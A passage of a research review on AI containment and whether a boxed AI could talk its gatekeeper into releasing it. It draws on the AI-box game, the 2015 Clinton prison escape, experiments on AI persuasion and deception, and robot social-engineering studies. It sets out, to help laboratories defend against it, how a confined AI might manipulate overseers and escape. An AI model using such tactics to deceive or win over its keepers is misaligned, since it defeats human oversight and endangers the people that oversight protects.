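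Finally, the gatekeeper has to decide alone. A reader of the frustrated AI player's post said that their natural response to a real boxed AI would be to sleep on its proposal and ask other smart people. The rules let the gatekeeper quote imaginary friends but not talk to real ones, and a week's delay happens only in the text of the game. *The AI Box Box*, a critical essay, also lists isolation among the guard's handicaps, along with unclear goals and being so close to failure. It grants, however, that a lone hacker or a careless company might build an AI under such conditions.

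Yudkowsky suggested variants with committees of gatekeepers for anybody who had the time, and he never claimed that relying on one isolated person was sensible. Several gatekeepers are harder to persuade than one, as long as the same argument doesn't work on all of them. A real delay might help even more, if SoundLogic's change of mind is typical. A laboratory could easily require that a gatekeeper still want the release after a week without speaking to the AI.

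### Prisons as evidence

Another of Datawitch's readers asked whether prisoners and guards play the same game a million times a day, with the prisoners almost always losing. The challenge is fair. New York alone held about 53,000 people in 54 prisons in 2016, and although most of them presumably wanted to leave, very few talked their way out.

But counting escapes understates how often prisoners influence staff. If a prisoner gets a guard to break a rule by bringing in food, passing on a message or arranging a move to another cell, no list of escapes will include it. Most prisoners who manage this still face walls, fences and armed officers, so persuasion might succeed quite often while escapes remain rare.

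Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom point out in their 2012 paper on oracle AIs that confinement works better on petty criminals than on mafia bosses. An AI worth boxing would presumably resemble the boss in intelligence, since its keepers built it for its abilities, but a boss also has money and followers outside prison and a reputation that makes his threats believable. A newly built AI that has never left its box has none of these. The comparison with a boss fits better if people outside already depend on the AI, or if earlier versions of it are running outside confinement.

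### How two prisoners got help at Clinton

On the night of 5 June 2015, Richard Matt and David Sweat, both serving sentences for murder, escaped from Clinton Correctional Facility, a maximum-security prison in northern New York. They had cut through their cell walls and a pipe, and they climbed out of a manhole outside the prison. New York's Inspector General, Catherine Leahy Scott, investigated for a year. Her 150-page report draws on more than 175 interviews, including interviews with Sweat and the employee who helped him most, according to the Rockefeller Institute's *Ten Years Later*.

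That employee was Joyce Mitchell, a civilian who supervised prisoners in the tailor shop. In statements to police summarised by ABC7 News (2015), she said that Matt made her "feel special" and that she began to do him favours. The first was a telephone call to his daughter. She then brought him two pairs of glasses with lights on them, followed by a screwdriver bit and hacksaw blades. Later he wanted more blades, two chisels and a punch, and she brought those too. She said that he had kissed her in the shop at the end of April and that his sexual demands had grown from there. She said she took part in the plot because of the attention both men gave her and "the thought of a different life".

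She gave a somewhat different account in a later interview, reported by Time. She had felt that her husband no longer loved her, and supposed that the two men "saw my weakness". In this version, she began by bringing them cookies and brownies, and nobody ever stopped her. When they asked for tools, she told them she couldn't get any, and gave in only after Matt threatened to have her husband hurt.

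Mitchell had reasons to say she had been led on or frightened, so neither account is reliable about her motives. The Inspector General's findings conflict with parts of both. According to WTSP (2016), the Inspector General concluded that the men began plotting in January 2015 and had Mitchell's help immediately. That leaves little time for her to have moved gradually from bringing brownies to smuggling blades once the plot began. But the bond was older than the plot. Mitchell had long had a reputation for getting too close to prisoners, and officials had already looked into her relationship with Sweat, so the plotters seem to have chosen someone who was already partway to helping them.

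The same pattern of small favours first is easier to follow with Gene Palmer, an officer with 27 years' experience. He bought art supplies for Sweat about two years before the escape, according to the statement described in Good Morning America's *Corrections Officer Gene Palmer Gave Prison Escapees Paint and Tools*. Matt gave him elaborate paintings and told him what other prisoners were up to. From November 2014 Palmer lent the men a screwdriver and pliers four times. He also let Sweat work on electrical boxes from the catwalk behind the cells so that the two prisoners could cook better. Palmer said he was doing Matt a favour.

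In late May Palmer carried Matt a package of frozen meat from Mitchell, who had hidden tools in it. Palmer said he didn't know about the tools, and Mitchell said the same. If both told the truth, he had become a courier for an escape without deciding to help one. The escape route later ran through the catwalks, although the district attorney did not think the borrowed pliers had played any part in the escape. Palmer acted less innocently afterward, when he burned some of the paintings and buried others in the woods.

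Mitchell did not carry out the most important request. She had agreed to meet the men at midnight with a car and run away with them, but she panicked that night and stayed home. Without a car, Matt and Sweat had to hide in the forest while more than 1,000 officers searched for them. Police killed Matt three weeks after the escape and captured Sweat two days later. Months of attention had persuaded Mitchell to supply blades but not to leave her husband. A persuader who depends on one helper for several steps needs the helper's resolve to last through the final step, which is the hardest for the helper to take.

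### The checks that nobody made

Mitchell's help would have been useless if front-gate officers had searched her bag. Prison policy required them to search what employees brought in, but they did not. Her supervisors knew that she was too friendly with prisoners but left her in charge of the shop where Matt and Sweat worked. One supervisor testified that short staffing and pressure to keep up production had left them no choice. An inquiry into her relationship with Sweat had ended for lack of evidence.

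Officers inside the cell block also missed the preparations for the escape. Sweat left his cell on 85 nights to work on the route. Officers should have made more than 400 checks during those nights, and a single proper one would have exposed him. Matt's cell had a floor area of only 48 square feet. In March an officer recorded a search of it but missed a hole of about 18 by 14 inches in the back wall, as WAMC's *Inspector General Releases Scathing Report On Prison Escape* (2016) describes.

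If each of those 400 checks had independently had just a 1% chance of being done properly, the chance of all of them failing would have been only about 2%. So they were almost certainly not independent. Presumably the same few officers did the rounds night after night and had got used to assuming that everybody was in bed. The 400 checks therefore worked more like a single safeguard, which had already failed before Sweat first left his cell.

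Matt and Sweat won over two people and relied on the habits of everyone else, including officers who skipped the counts without being persuaded to. The same could happen at a laboratory if one gatekeeper gives in and the reviewers who should notice have been approving the logs without reading them.

These habits persisted despite earlier warnings and the scandal. Two murderers had escaped from Elmira, another maximum-security prison in New York, in 2003, and the Inspector General found the circumstances similar. The state replaced Clinton's leadership after 2015, but in 2017 another civilian employee there had an improper relationship with a prisoner, which led to surprise inspections at four prisons. BTPM (2018) reported that inspectors found officers asleep, unsecured confidential records and open basement doors.

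### From a prisoner to an AI

| | AI-box game | Clinton | A boxed AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of contact | Two to four hours | Months or years | Whatever the keepers allow |
| What a helper risks | Pride and perhaps money | Job, liberty and other people's safety | Possibly a great many lives |
| Advice from colleagues | Forbidden by the rules | Available, but the helpers hid what they were doing | Compulsory, if the keepers insist |
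| Record of the conversation | Complete but secret | Very little beyond a few notes | Complete, if the keepers save it |
| Work left once a helper agrees | None | 85 nights of cutting | Very little for a release, much more for a plan that needs people |

Long contact with one employee is the part of this case that applies most directly to a confined AI. Matt had time to learn what Mitchell lacked and what Palmer liked, and an AI that talks to the same gatekeeper every day could learn such things too, if it keeps its memory. The helper also had to hide each favour from colleagues, which made it harder to ask them for advice about the next one.

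Palmer's case is probably closer to an AI's situation than Mitchell's, because he wanted pictures and information, which a boxed AI could supply through a screen. Mitchell wanted to be loved and to start again somewhere else with a man she saw every working day. The men could touch her, and could promise a life together because they were human and expected to have one. An AI with only a text channel would have none of these advantages, though a lonely person might not need all of them to form an attachment. Matt could also make credible threats against her husband. A boxed AI would find that difficult, for the same reason that it can't easily pay a bribe.

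Other differences favour the AI. Matt and Sweat each had one body, and a three-week search ended their escape. If a released AI had copied itself to several places, finding one copy would not end its escape. An AI might also think much faster than its gatekeeper and prepare every reply as carefully as a human player prepares a whole script. The prisoners had months to plan, but when Mitchell hesitated, they had to answer her as quickly as people do in ordinary conversation.

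An AI's keepers, unlike the prison, can save every word it writes and give the log to someone who has never spoken to it. That reader would have to object even to requests that look harmless, such as one to phone a prisoner's daughter. New York's prisons already had a similarly strict rule, under which even food from an employee was contraband. The first batch of brownies broke that rule, and an officer at the gate who had never met Matt could have enforced it by opening a bag.

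## Experiments on persuasion in text conversation

Games and prison escapes show that persuasion sometimes works on people who ought to refuse, but not how often it works or whether an AI would be better at it than a person. Experiments can help answer both questions, because researchers can randomly assign thousands of people to talk with an AI, talk with a skilled human, or discuss something unrelated. But very little is at stake. The participants are paid volunteers with nothing to guard, who discuss public policy or decide what to do with a small bonus.

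*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest comparison of AI with skilled people. The researchers, who worked mainly at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations aimed at persuading 6,923 people.

### AI against skilled people

In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a partner, and then rated it again. Software chose the partner at random, and nobody told the participants whether the partner was a person or an AI. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, with six messages from each side.

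People's answers can change between two ratings even if nobody tries to persuade them, for example because they have had more time to think. To allow for this, a control group chatted with an AI about a topic unrelated to politics. A percentage-point effect is the average shift on the 0 to 100 scale compared with that group. An effect of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10, or that one person in five moved by 50 and the rest did not move.

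The researchers gave the human persuaders a good chance by offering a £1,000 prize to the best of them and letting the debaters choose the policy positions that everyone argued for.

| Human persuaders | Selection and preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 selected laypeople | Top performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
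| 19 professional canvassers | Typically about 10,000 career conversations, and a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | Semifinalists or better at major international competitions, with about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's own effect was about 13 points, nearly three times that of random laypeople and about one and a half times that of the debaters. The last row compares the coached debaters with the AI in the same experiment. Measured the same way, the debaters were 6.0 points behind the AI before coaching. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to the various groups of humans.

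No individual did better than the AI either. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments, and the best reached 9.9 points. Persuaders within each group differed surprisingly little, so fifteen minutes of typing to a stranger may leave little room for individual talent.

Some features of the setup held the humans back. They couldn't paste in prepared text or start a reply while waiting for their partner's message. The canvassers normally talk to people out loud, and might have done better by voice or in person. The results apply to text conversations between strangers, which is also the usual situation for a new gatekeeper and a boxed AI.

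### The role of speed and volume

The coaching tool let the debaters practise against the AI, reread their old conversations with a note of how much each had persuaded the other person, and see what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, too little to distinguish from chance.

Restricting the length and speed of the AI's replies made much more difference. Debaters had written about 54 words per reply and taken 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 either way. Because they restricted length and speed together, the test can't show which matters more.

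The restricted AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups of humans and versions of the AI, the number of claims predicted persuasive effect very well. Once the researchers controlled for the number of claims, they could no longer detect a difference between AI and humans. The restricted AI made a third as many claims but kept about 70% of its effect, so the returns diminish. If claims explain the whole difference and each doubling adds the same amount, a doubling is worth about 2.6 points. Going from 37 claims to 74 would then add no more than going from 12 to 24, and would give the other person much more to read.

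An earlier and larger study also suggested that information was the main mechanism. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue about 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 British adults. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible had an effect of 8.3 points, which rose to 10.6 when they were told to concentrate on facts and evidence. Techniques that psychologists had recommended, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, had smaller effects, and some made the models less persuasive than the plain instruction did.

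Tailoring arguments to the individual added only about 0.4 points on average and never more than 1. This seems to be only weak evidence against an AI being able to find and use each person's weaknesses, because the models had only the person's first rating, a short explanation of it and, in some versions, basic facts such as age and party. Richard Matt knew far more about Joyce Mitchell when he asked her for tools at Clinton.

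Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, gaining about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing used to train them. Later training mattered more, and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that are thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points. Training for persuasion also raised a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the weaker GPT-4o version. Developers therefore can't assume that a small model is unpersuasive.

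The models that made the most claims also tended to be less accurate. When told to rely on information, the more persuasive version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% otherwise. The errors seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims, because telling another model to invent evidence made it less accurate but no more persuasive. In the 2026 experiments, the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether people felt their partner had lied.

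These findings suggest some easy restrictions for a boxed AI. Its keepers could limit it to 50 words per reply and make it wait a minute and a half before each one. They could also let it write reports but not reply to readers, since a single 200-word message had only about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. But the limits on length and speed would only bring the AI down to the level of a coached debater, and people typing at human speed talked their way out in Yudkowsky's game.

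### How long the effect lasts

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, and 2,782 of them rated the same policies, typically ten months after the conversation. Among these participants, the AI conversations had originally shifted ratings by 12.9 points, but the difference from the control group was now only 1.9 points. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In the earlier project, about 40% of the effect remained after one month.

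The fading of persuasive effects matters a lot in politics, where the vote may be months away, but it would protect a gatekeeper only if the laboratory made them wait before releasing the AI. Judging by these figures, a week is probably too short for much of the effect to fade by itself, so the gatekeeper should spend that week with people who disagree with the AI.

### From opinions to actions

A confined AI needs its gatekeeper to act, and getting the gatekeeper to agree with it may not be enough. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg's group measured an action, donating real money. They hired 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. Participants talked with either a canvasser or an AI, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity.

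People who had talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more than the control group, over three times the 6.6 pence increase among those who had talked to a canvasser. The AI raised the share of people who gave anything by only 6 percentage points more than the canvassers did, so most of its advantage came from larger gifts. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

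*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which AI models talked to 14,779 British adults about eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive messages from the organisation behind the petition. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and by 19.7 in the second.

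The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Focusing on information about the issue was among the best approaches for changing opinions but the worst of eight for getting people to sign, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Letting the AI choose among all the other approaches raised signing the most, by 23.7 points. The researchers found no correlation between effects on opinion and effects on action. But they compared only 15 versions of the AI in one experiment and eight in the other, so they could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

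The AI mostly changed the opinions of people who had not supported the cause and the behaviour of people who already did. This suggests that a gatekeeper who privately thinks the AI deserves more freedom is a greater risk to a laboratory than one who would first have to be persuaded of that. Similarly, Mitchell was already fond of the two prisoners when they asked her for blades.

### Arguing back

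People may also treat an AI differently from a person. Geoff Tomaino, a marketing researcher at the University of Florida, and S. Jung ran experiments in which people discussed questions of taste, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some people believed they were talking to another participant and others believed they were talking to an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) explains that people argued back less when they thought their partner was an AI, and it persuaded them more as a result. They saw little point in arguing because they thought the AI's opinions were fixed.

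The researchers Tormala and Lu found that people were more open to a message they disagreed with if they were told it came from an AI, because they thought an AI was better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them than a person would be (Stanford University, 2025).

A gatekeeper always knows that they are talking to an AI. If these results carry over, this could weaken their resistance, since many people argue to win rather than to protect themselves. But the last of Tormala and Lu's three reasons should not apply, because a gatekeeper has been told that the AI may be trying to persuade them. They may well argue harder than someone chatting about exercise.

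### Lies, hidden aims and bad advice

Most of the AIs described so far argued for positions a reasonable person might hold. A misaligned AI would need to persuade people of things that are false or bad for them, so experiments on deception are more relevant.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI then argued either for or against the theory. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o with nearly all its safeguards removed, belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The ordinary GPT-4o was about as persuasive as the altered version on both sides. So truth gave the AI no advantage on average, although very large changes of mind were more common when it argued against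 the theory.

Participants could not reliably tell which AI was misleading them. In the first experiment, they rated the one that promoted conspiracies as more informative and easier to work with, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to it. But when an AI went back over the conversation and corrected the false claims, belief dropped below its starting level. The correction came immediately, from a source that could identify the false claims. A gatekeeper would need a colleague who could do the same, which is hard if the AI has more knowledge than either of them.

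Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut its success at promoting conspiracies by about two-thirds, to 4.6 points, but barely affected its success at refuting them. Its success at promoting them fell partly because it sometimes started presenting the facts and ended up arguing against the theory. When it did follow its instructions, it could still mislead people by choosing true but suggestive statements and leaving out the context. A gatekeeper who checks each claim separately would not catch this.

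Among newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro raised belief in conspiracies by 16 to 23 points when instructed to, while GPT-5.2 mostly refused and lowered it by 14 points. Claude had the largest effect of those three, although it made the fewest false claims. A developer can evidently train a model not to promote conspiracies, but a misaligned AI might do so anyway.

People can also make bad choices without adopting any false theory. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people imaginary decisions about purchases or personal conflicts, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Some people talked to an AI that was trying to help them, and others to one with a hidden aim of steering them to a harmful option. In the decisions about personal conflicts, 42% of people switched to a harmful option after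 talking to the manipulative AI, compared with 13% after talking to the helpful one. In the decisions about purchases, about 60% switched after talking to the manipulative AI, compared with 28% for the helpful one (36% in the paper's abstract).

Giving the AI a list of established psychological tactics did not make it more successful, and may have made people more suspicious. Among those deciding about money, 29% mentioned signs of a hidden motive when the AI had the list, compared with 13% when it was given only its aim. Most people in both groups still called the AI helpful. The choices were hypothetical, though, so people had little reason to look closely at the advice.

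Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave people such a reason in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. Participants took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. A partner, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried to steer them to the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Human partners earned bonuses for succeeding. Participants knew that their partner might be an AI and that the partner's input "may or may not be helpful".

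People who took the quiz alone got 70% of the questions right. They got 62% right when a motivated but untrained person argued for the wrong answer, and 55% when Claude did, so Claude lowered accuracy by about twice as much. The quiz takers were paid to be right and had received a mild warning.

Claude started the quiz about 13 points ahead of the humans at getting people to choose its answer, but its lead shrank by about 1 point with each question. People who had stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one followed it 60% of the time from then on, instead of 73%. Human partners lost no influence in the same situation. A gatekeeper who catches a boxed AI in one obvious lie may become considerably harder to persuade. However, Claude had to lie on about half the questions, and a patient AI could lie far less often.

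The two research groups disagree about why AI persuades so well. Liu and colleagues found that Claude used more words of total certainty, such as "completely", and that this explained some of its advantage. Hackenburg's group looked for the same pattern in 2026, but their AIs used fewer such words than people did. The explanation that AIs persuade through the volume of information they give fits more of the evidence, though confidence may be more persuasive in a quiz with two possible answers than in a discussion of policy.

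*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) examined both manipulation and its results in nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Gemini 3 Pro talked to participants about public policy, investments or food supplements, with a hidden aim of moving them towards one option. A comparison group read cards that were biased in the same way. Participants could then act on their decision, for example by staking part of a bonus on their investment plan. The funds, supplements and charities were invented, and the researchers told everyone this afterwards.

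The AI was far more effective than the cards on investments, less so on policy, and least effective on health. In one comparison about supplements, it did worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences. Results in India differed from those in Britain and the United States on nearly every measure. A single score for how manipulative a model is would not capture these differences, and none of the three subjects closely resembles a request for a network connection.

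When the researchers told Gemini to use manipulative tactics in the policy conversations, 30% of its replies contained at least one. When they gave it only a hidden aim and told it not to deceive, 9% did. Gemini was usually about as successful under both sets of instructions. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less success, while disparaging other people and making the participant doubt their surroundings were correlated with more. Gemini may have turned to fear and guilt mainly when somebody was already resisting, so these correlations don't show that the tactics backfire. But they suggest that searching logs for threats and emotional pressure would miss a lot of effective persuasion.

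### Acting against one's own interest

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their self-interest. A fair test of this prediction needs trained human persuaders and an action that is actually bad for the person who takes it. Each of the experiments lacks at least one of these.

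| Experiment | Human rivals | What yielding cost the participant |
|---|---|---|
| Policy debates (Hackenburg and colleagues) | Elite debaters and canvassers | Nothing |
| Charity gifts (Hackenburg and colleagues) | Canvassers | Up to £1, for a cause they may well have supported |
| Quiz (Liu and colleagues) | Paid but untrained people | Part of their earnings |
| Harmful choices (Sabour and colleagues) | None | Nothing, because the choices were imaginary |
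| Investments and supplements (Akbulut and colleagues) | None | Apparently part of a bonus |

The prediction therefore hasn't been disproved, but it looks less likely to be right than it did in 2025. AI has beaten trained people at every task on which researchers have directly compared them by text, and it has beaten untrained people at getting others to give wrong answers that cost them money. It would be odd if trained people were better only at persuading others to do things that lose them money. Repeating the quiz with professional salespeople and a current model would be a cheap and harmless way to test this for small losses, but no ethics committee would approve a test with large ones.

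Even if the prediction is correct, a gatekeeper has limited protection. An AI could argue that releasing it would cure the gatekeeper's sick child or save thousands of strangers. A gatekeeper who believed this would either not see the release as against their own interest or think it worth the sacrifice.

### A gatekeeper and a paid participant

A trained, warned gatekeeper would differ from the people in these experiments in many ways, some of which would make the gatekeeper harder to persuade and others easier.

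| Difference | Paid participant | Gatekeeper | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | Often unsure or mildly opposed | Has firmly decided to refuse | Gatekeeper |
| Cost of a mistake | Nothing, or a few pounds | Possibly many lives | Gatekeeper |
| Warning and training | Little or none | As much as the laboratory provides | Gatekeeper, by an unknown amount |
| Advice from others | Alone with the chat | Colleagues can read the log | Gatekeeper, if they use it |
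| Knowing it is an AI | Often not told | Certain | Unclear |
| Length of contact | Minutes | Perhaps months | Mostly the AI |
| What the AI can offer | Arguments about policy, or advice | Cures, wealth, or help with a personal problem | AI |
| The AI's ability | Public models from 2024 to 2026 | Perhaps far greater | AI |
| Undoing a mistake | Researchers explain and correct it | May be impossible | AI |

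Probably the most important difference between a gatekeeper and a survey participant is that a gatekeeper's mistake has serious consequences. Survey participants can change their answers out of politeness or curiosity, and an average shift of 13 points on a policy question can't be converted into a probability that a gatekeeper would release the AI. A gatekeeper who went from 2% to 15% in favour of release would still refuse. However, the AI needs to persuade only one person once, so a laboratory should care less about the average shift than about the few people who shift the most. In Costello's first experiment, 7% of those who heard the case for a conspiracy moved at least 40 points towards believing it.

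Screening might remove some of those people. Costello's group found that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade, while frequent users of AI and people with more education were harder. Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, also identify trust in AI as one route by which models persuade. But screening has limits, because even among the least persuadable quarter of Costello's participants, arguing for a conspiracy instead of against it made a difference of 17.5 points, compared with 39 among the most persuadable quarter.

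Little is known about whether training helps people resist persuasion. The coaching in Hackenburg's experiments taught people to persuade others, and the quiz takers received only one mild warning. Professional experience is not enough by itself. Walsh, writing for the MIT Sloan School of Management, describes a study of 72 business consultants who tried to check GPT-4's answers during a problem-solving task. The more they pushed back, the more intensely it defended its answers. The article recommends checking answers outside the chat, which would also suit a gatekeeper, because questioning the AI gives it another opportunity to persuade.

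Long contact mostly favours the AI, though there is little experimental evidence for this. The quiz suggests that repetition can help people who catch the AI lying, and an eight-week field experiment with a covertly persuasive chatbot changed people's opinions very little. Neither study involved an AI that had a personal relationship with the user and was preparing for one particular request.

### How developers classify persuasion

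AI companies publish safety frameworks that list the abilities they consider most dangerous and what they will do if a model acquires them. The main developers disagree on whether persuasion belongs on the list. OpenAI's first framework, published in 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons. Its highest level for persuasion was an AI that could get almost anyone to act against their natural interest. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and said it would address it through its rules for model behaviour and its usage policies, which cover matters such as political campaigning.

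Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation in the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, in September 2025. The nine studies by Akbulut and colleagues grew out of the tests it ran on Gemini 3 Pro under that framework. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's policy set thresholds for weapons and for automated AI research but not for persuasion.

Legal rules also depend mostly on results. Akbulut's group points out that the European Union's AI Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The researchers argue that developers should also measure how often a model tries to manipulate people, because this is possible before release and an attempt can be wrong even if it fails.

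Google DeepMind's threshold covers manipulation as misuse, in which somebody uses a model to change other people's beliefs and behaviour and causes severe harm on a large scale. A confined AI manipulating its gatekeeper would be acting for itself, and would have to persuade only one person. To test for that, a developer would need to study its own staff in long conversations with a model whose goal required their help, and count how many helped it.

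## Experiments with robots that share a room with people

An AI with a body could ask for help in places where a chatbot has no screen, such as at a locked door. People might also find it harder to refuse a machine standing in front of them. Researchers tested both ideas with robots, mostly between 2011 and 2023. Some of the robots followed a script, and hidden people operated the others, a setup called "Wizard of Oz". The experiments therefore measure how people treat a robot that asks for something, but not how well an AI would choose what to ask for.

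### In the room or on a screen

*The Benefits of Interactions with Physically Present Robots over Video-Displayed Agents* (Bainbridge, Hart and Kim, 2011) tested the effect of a robot's presence by having the same robot give people simple tasks, such as moving books, either in person or on live video. When the robot told people to throw books into a bin, they were more likely to do so if it was in the room. They also left more space around it when it was there in person. However, those who saw it on video may simply have doubted that they had understood such a strange instruction.

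*The benefit of being physically present* (Li, 2015) reviewed 33 experiments that compared robots with on-screen characters. Robots were generally more persuasive in the room than on video, and people liked them better and did better at tasks with them. People responded no differently to a robot on video than to an animated character, so an AI would gain little from showing people a robot body that is somewhere else. Li compared only the direction of the results, so the review gives no average effect to set beside the percentage-point effects of text conversations.

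A research group that included Aaron Powers and Sara Kiesler found that people who heard health advice from a robot in the room were more likely to choose a healthy snack than people who heard it from a screen. But in a health interview by the same group, people disclosed least to the physical robot and forgot more of the conversation, although they spent longer with it and liked it better. Being in the room may help a robot persuade people to do something simple, but not help it get personal information from them.

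A character on a screen can also be persuasive. Schneeberger and colleagues had either an animated character or a human on video chat tell people to do up to 18 increasingly embarrassing things, such as galloping like a horse. About 45% of people did all 18 in both cases.

### At a locked door

A robot, unlike a chatbot, can make use of physical access to a building. In *Piggybacking Robots* (2017), Booth, Tompkin and colleagues placed a small wheeled robot at the doors of two Harvard student residences on several evenings in March 2016. The doors opened only with a key card, and signs discouraged residents from letting anyone follow them in. Less than a week earlier, students had received an email about thieves who got in by following residents.

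As people approached, the robot said, "Hello! Would you let me in?" A hidden operator steered it and chose its words from a few stock phrases. In some trials the robot carried a box of cookies with the logo of Robot Grub, an invented delivery company, and said it was making a delivery. In others it started inside and asked to be let out. The study included 108 people in 72 trials.

| Robot's appearance and request | Let through by people on their own | Let through by groups |
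|---|---|---|
| Plain robot, asking to leave | 4 of 10 | 1 of 1 |
| Plain robot, asking to enter | 3 of 16 (19%) | 10 of 14 (71%) |
| Robot with cookies, asking to enter | 16 of 21 (76%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |

The cookies made a large difference to people who were alone. Many of those who met the plain robot at the entrance said they couldn't tell what it was for. When it carried cookies, almost everyone thought it was delivering them, and three-quarters held the door. The robot was otherwise the same, so having an obvious job gave it influence that its presence alone did not. The samples were small, though, and a result of 3 in 16 is compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 46%.

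Groups let the plain robot in much more often than individuals did, partly because any member of a group can hold the door. If each person independently had a 19% chance of letting the robot in, a pair would do so about 34% of the time. Most groups in the study were pairs, but groups let it in 71% of the time, so being with others probably also made people less cautious. A laboratory shouldn't assume that two gatekeepers will be more careful together than apart.

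In 15 trials somebody mentioned that the robot might be a bomb, and in 13 of those they helped it anyway. Booth and colleagues suggest that people may have assumed somebody else would deal with the danger. But the researchers also counted people who first mentioned a bomb in an interview afterwards, when the interviewer asked those who had helped what concerns they'd had. Some of them may not have thought of a bomb until then. The difference in helping between these trials and the others could also be due to chance, which alone would produce one as large about 8% of the time.

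One student froze when the robot spoke, then shouted for the security guard and ran to him. The guard, who knew about the experiment, let both the student and the robot in. Another student admitted helping only to share the video on Snapchat. Such reactions should become less common as people get used to robots, but fewer people might then be suspicious enough to walk away, as some students did.

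Office workers behaved in much the same way, despite strict orders to let nobody into a secured area. *Security Risks of Social Robots Used to Persuade and Manipulate* (Wolfert, Deschuyteneer and colleagues, 2020) tested Pepper, a child-sized humanoid robot, at the secured entrance of a building in Ghent, Belgium, that houses a microelectronics research institute. Of the 20 people Pepper asked to hold the door, eight let it in, eight ignored it, and four challenged it and refused. The researchers then had Pepper carry a pizza at lunchtime, and staff let it in every time, in about a dozen encounters. The pizza gave it an obvious job and a reason for not opening the door itself.

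Neither study tested a person making the same request, so they don't show that a robot is more likely to be let in than a person. People can also get through doors this way. Booth and colleagues cite a 1999 US government audit in which undercover agents followed airport employees into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts. Still, the two door studies are the most convincing evidence that a robot could cause a security breach, because the people at the doors didn't know they were in an experiment.

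### Personal questions and a small bet

In *Trust and Social Engineering in Human Robot Interaction*, Aroyo, Rea and colleagues (2018) tried a longer approach with iCub, a humanoid robot that looks like a child. They followed the hacker Kevin Mitnick's model of social engineering, in which an attacker learns about a target, builds trust and then exploits it. The details are in Aroyo's doctoral thesis, *Bringing Human Robot Interaction towards Trust and Social Engineering*.

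Each of 61 Italian participants was alone in a room with the robot iCub and had 20 minutes to find five hidden eggs for a prize of €7.50. Before the hunt, iCub chatted with them for a few minutes and asked for personal details such as their date of birth, their boss's name and their pet's name. Websites use questions like these to check a user's identity before resetting a password. Ninety-two percent of participants answered every question. Several said they felt freer to answer because a machine has no hidden motives, and one participant said the robot "behaves ethically, because someone ethical programmed it".

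During the hunt, iCub gave a hint whenever participants touched its chest, and the hints were always correct. Participants came to rely on it. When they failed to find the first egg where iCub had pointed, many searched elsewhere on their own. By the fifth egg, all of them went back to the robot for another hint.

The robot then offered a bet to the 37 people who had found all five eggs. If they found a sixth, they would double their prize, and if they failed, they would lose it. iCub encouraged them to try, and all 37 accepted, including people who had scored high on a test of reluctance to take risks. Sixteen found the egg. At that rate the bet was worth about €6.50, compared with the €7.50 they already had, so accepting it cost them about a euro on average. (The researchers actually paid everybody €15.)

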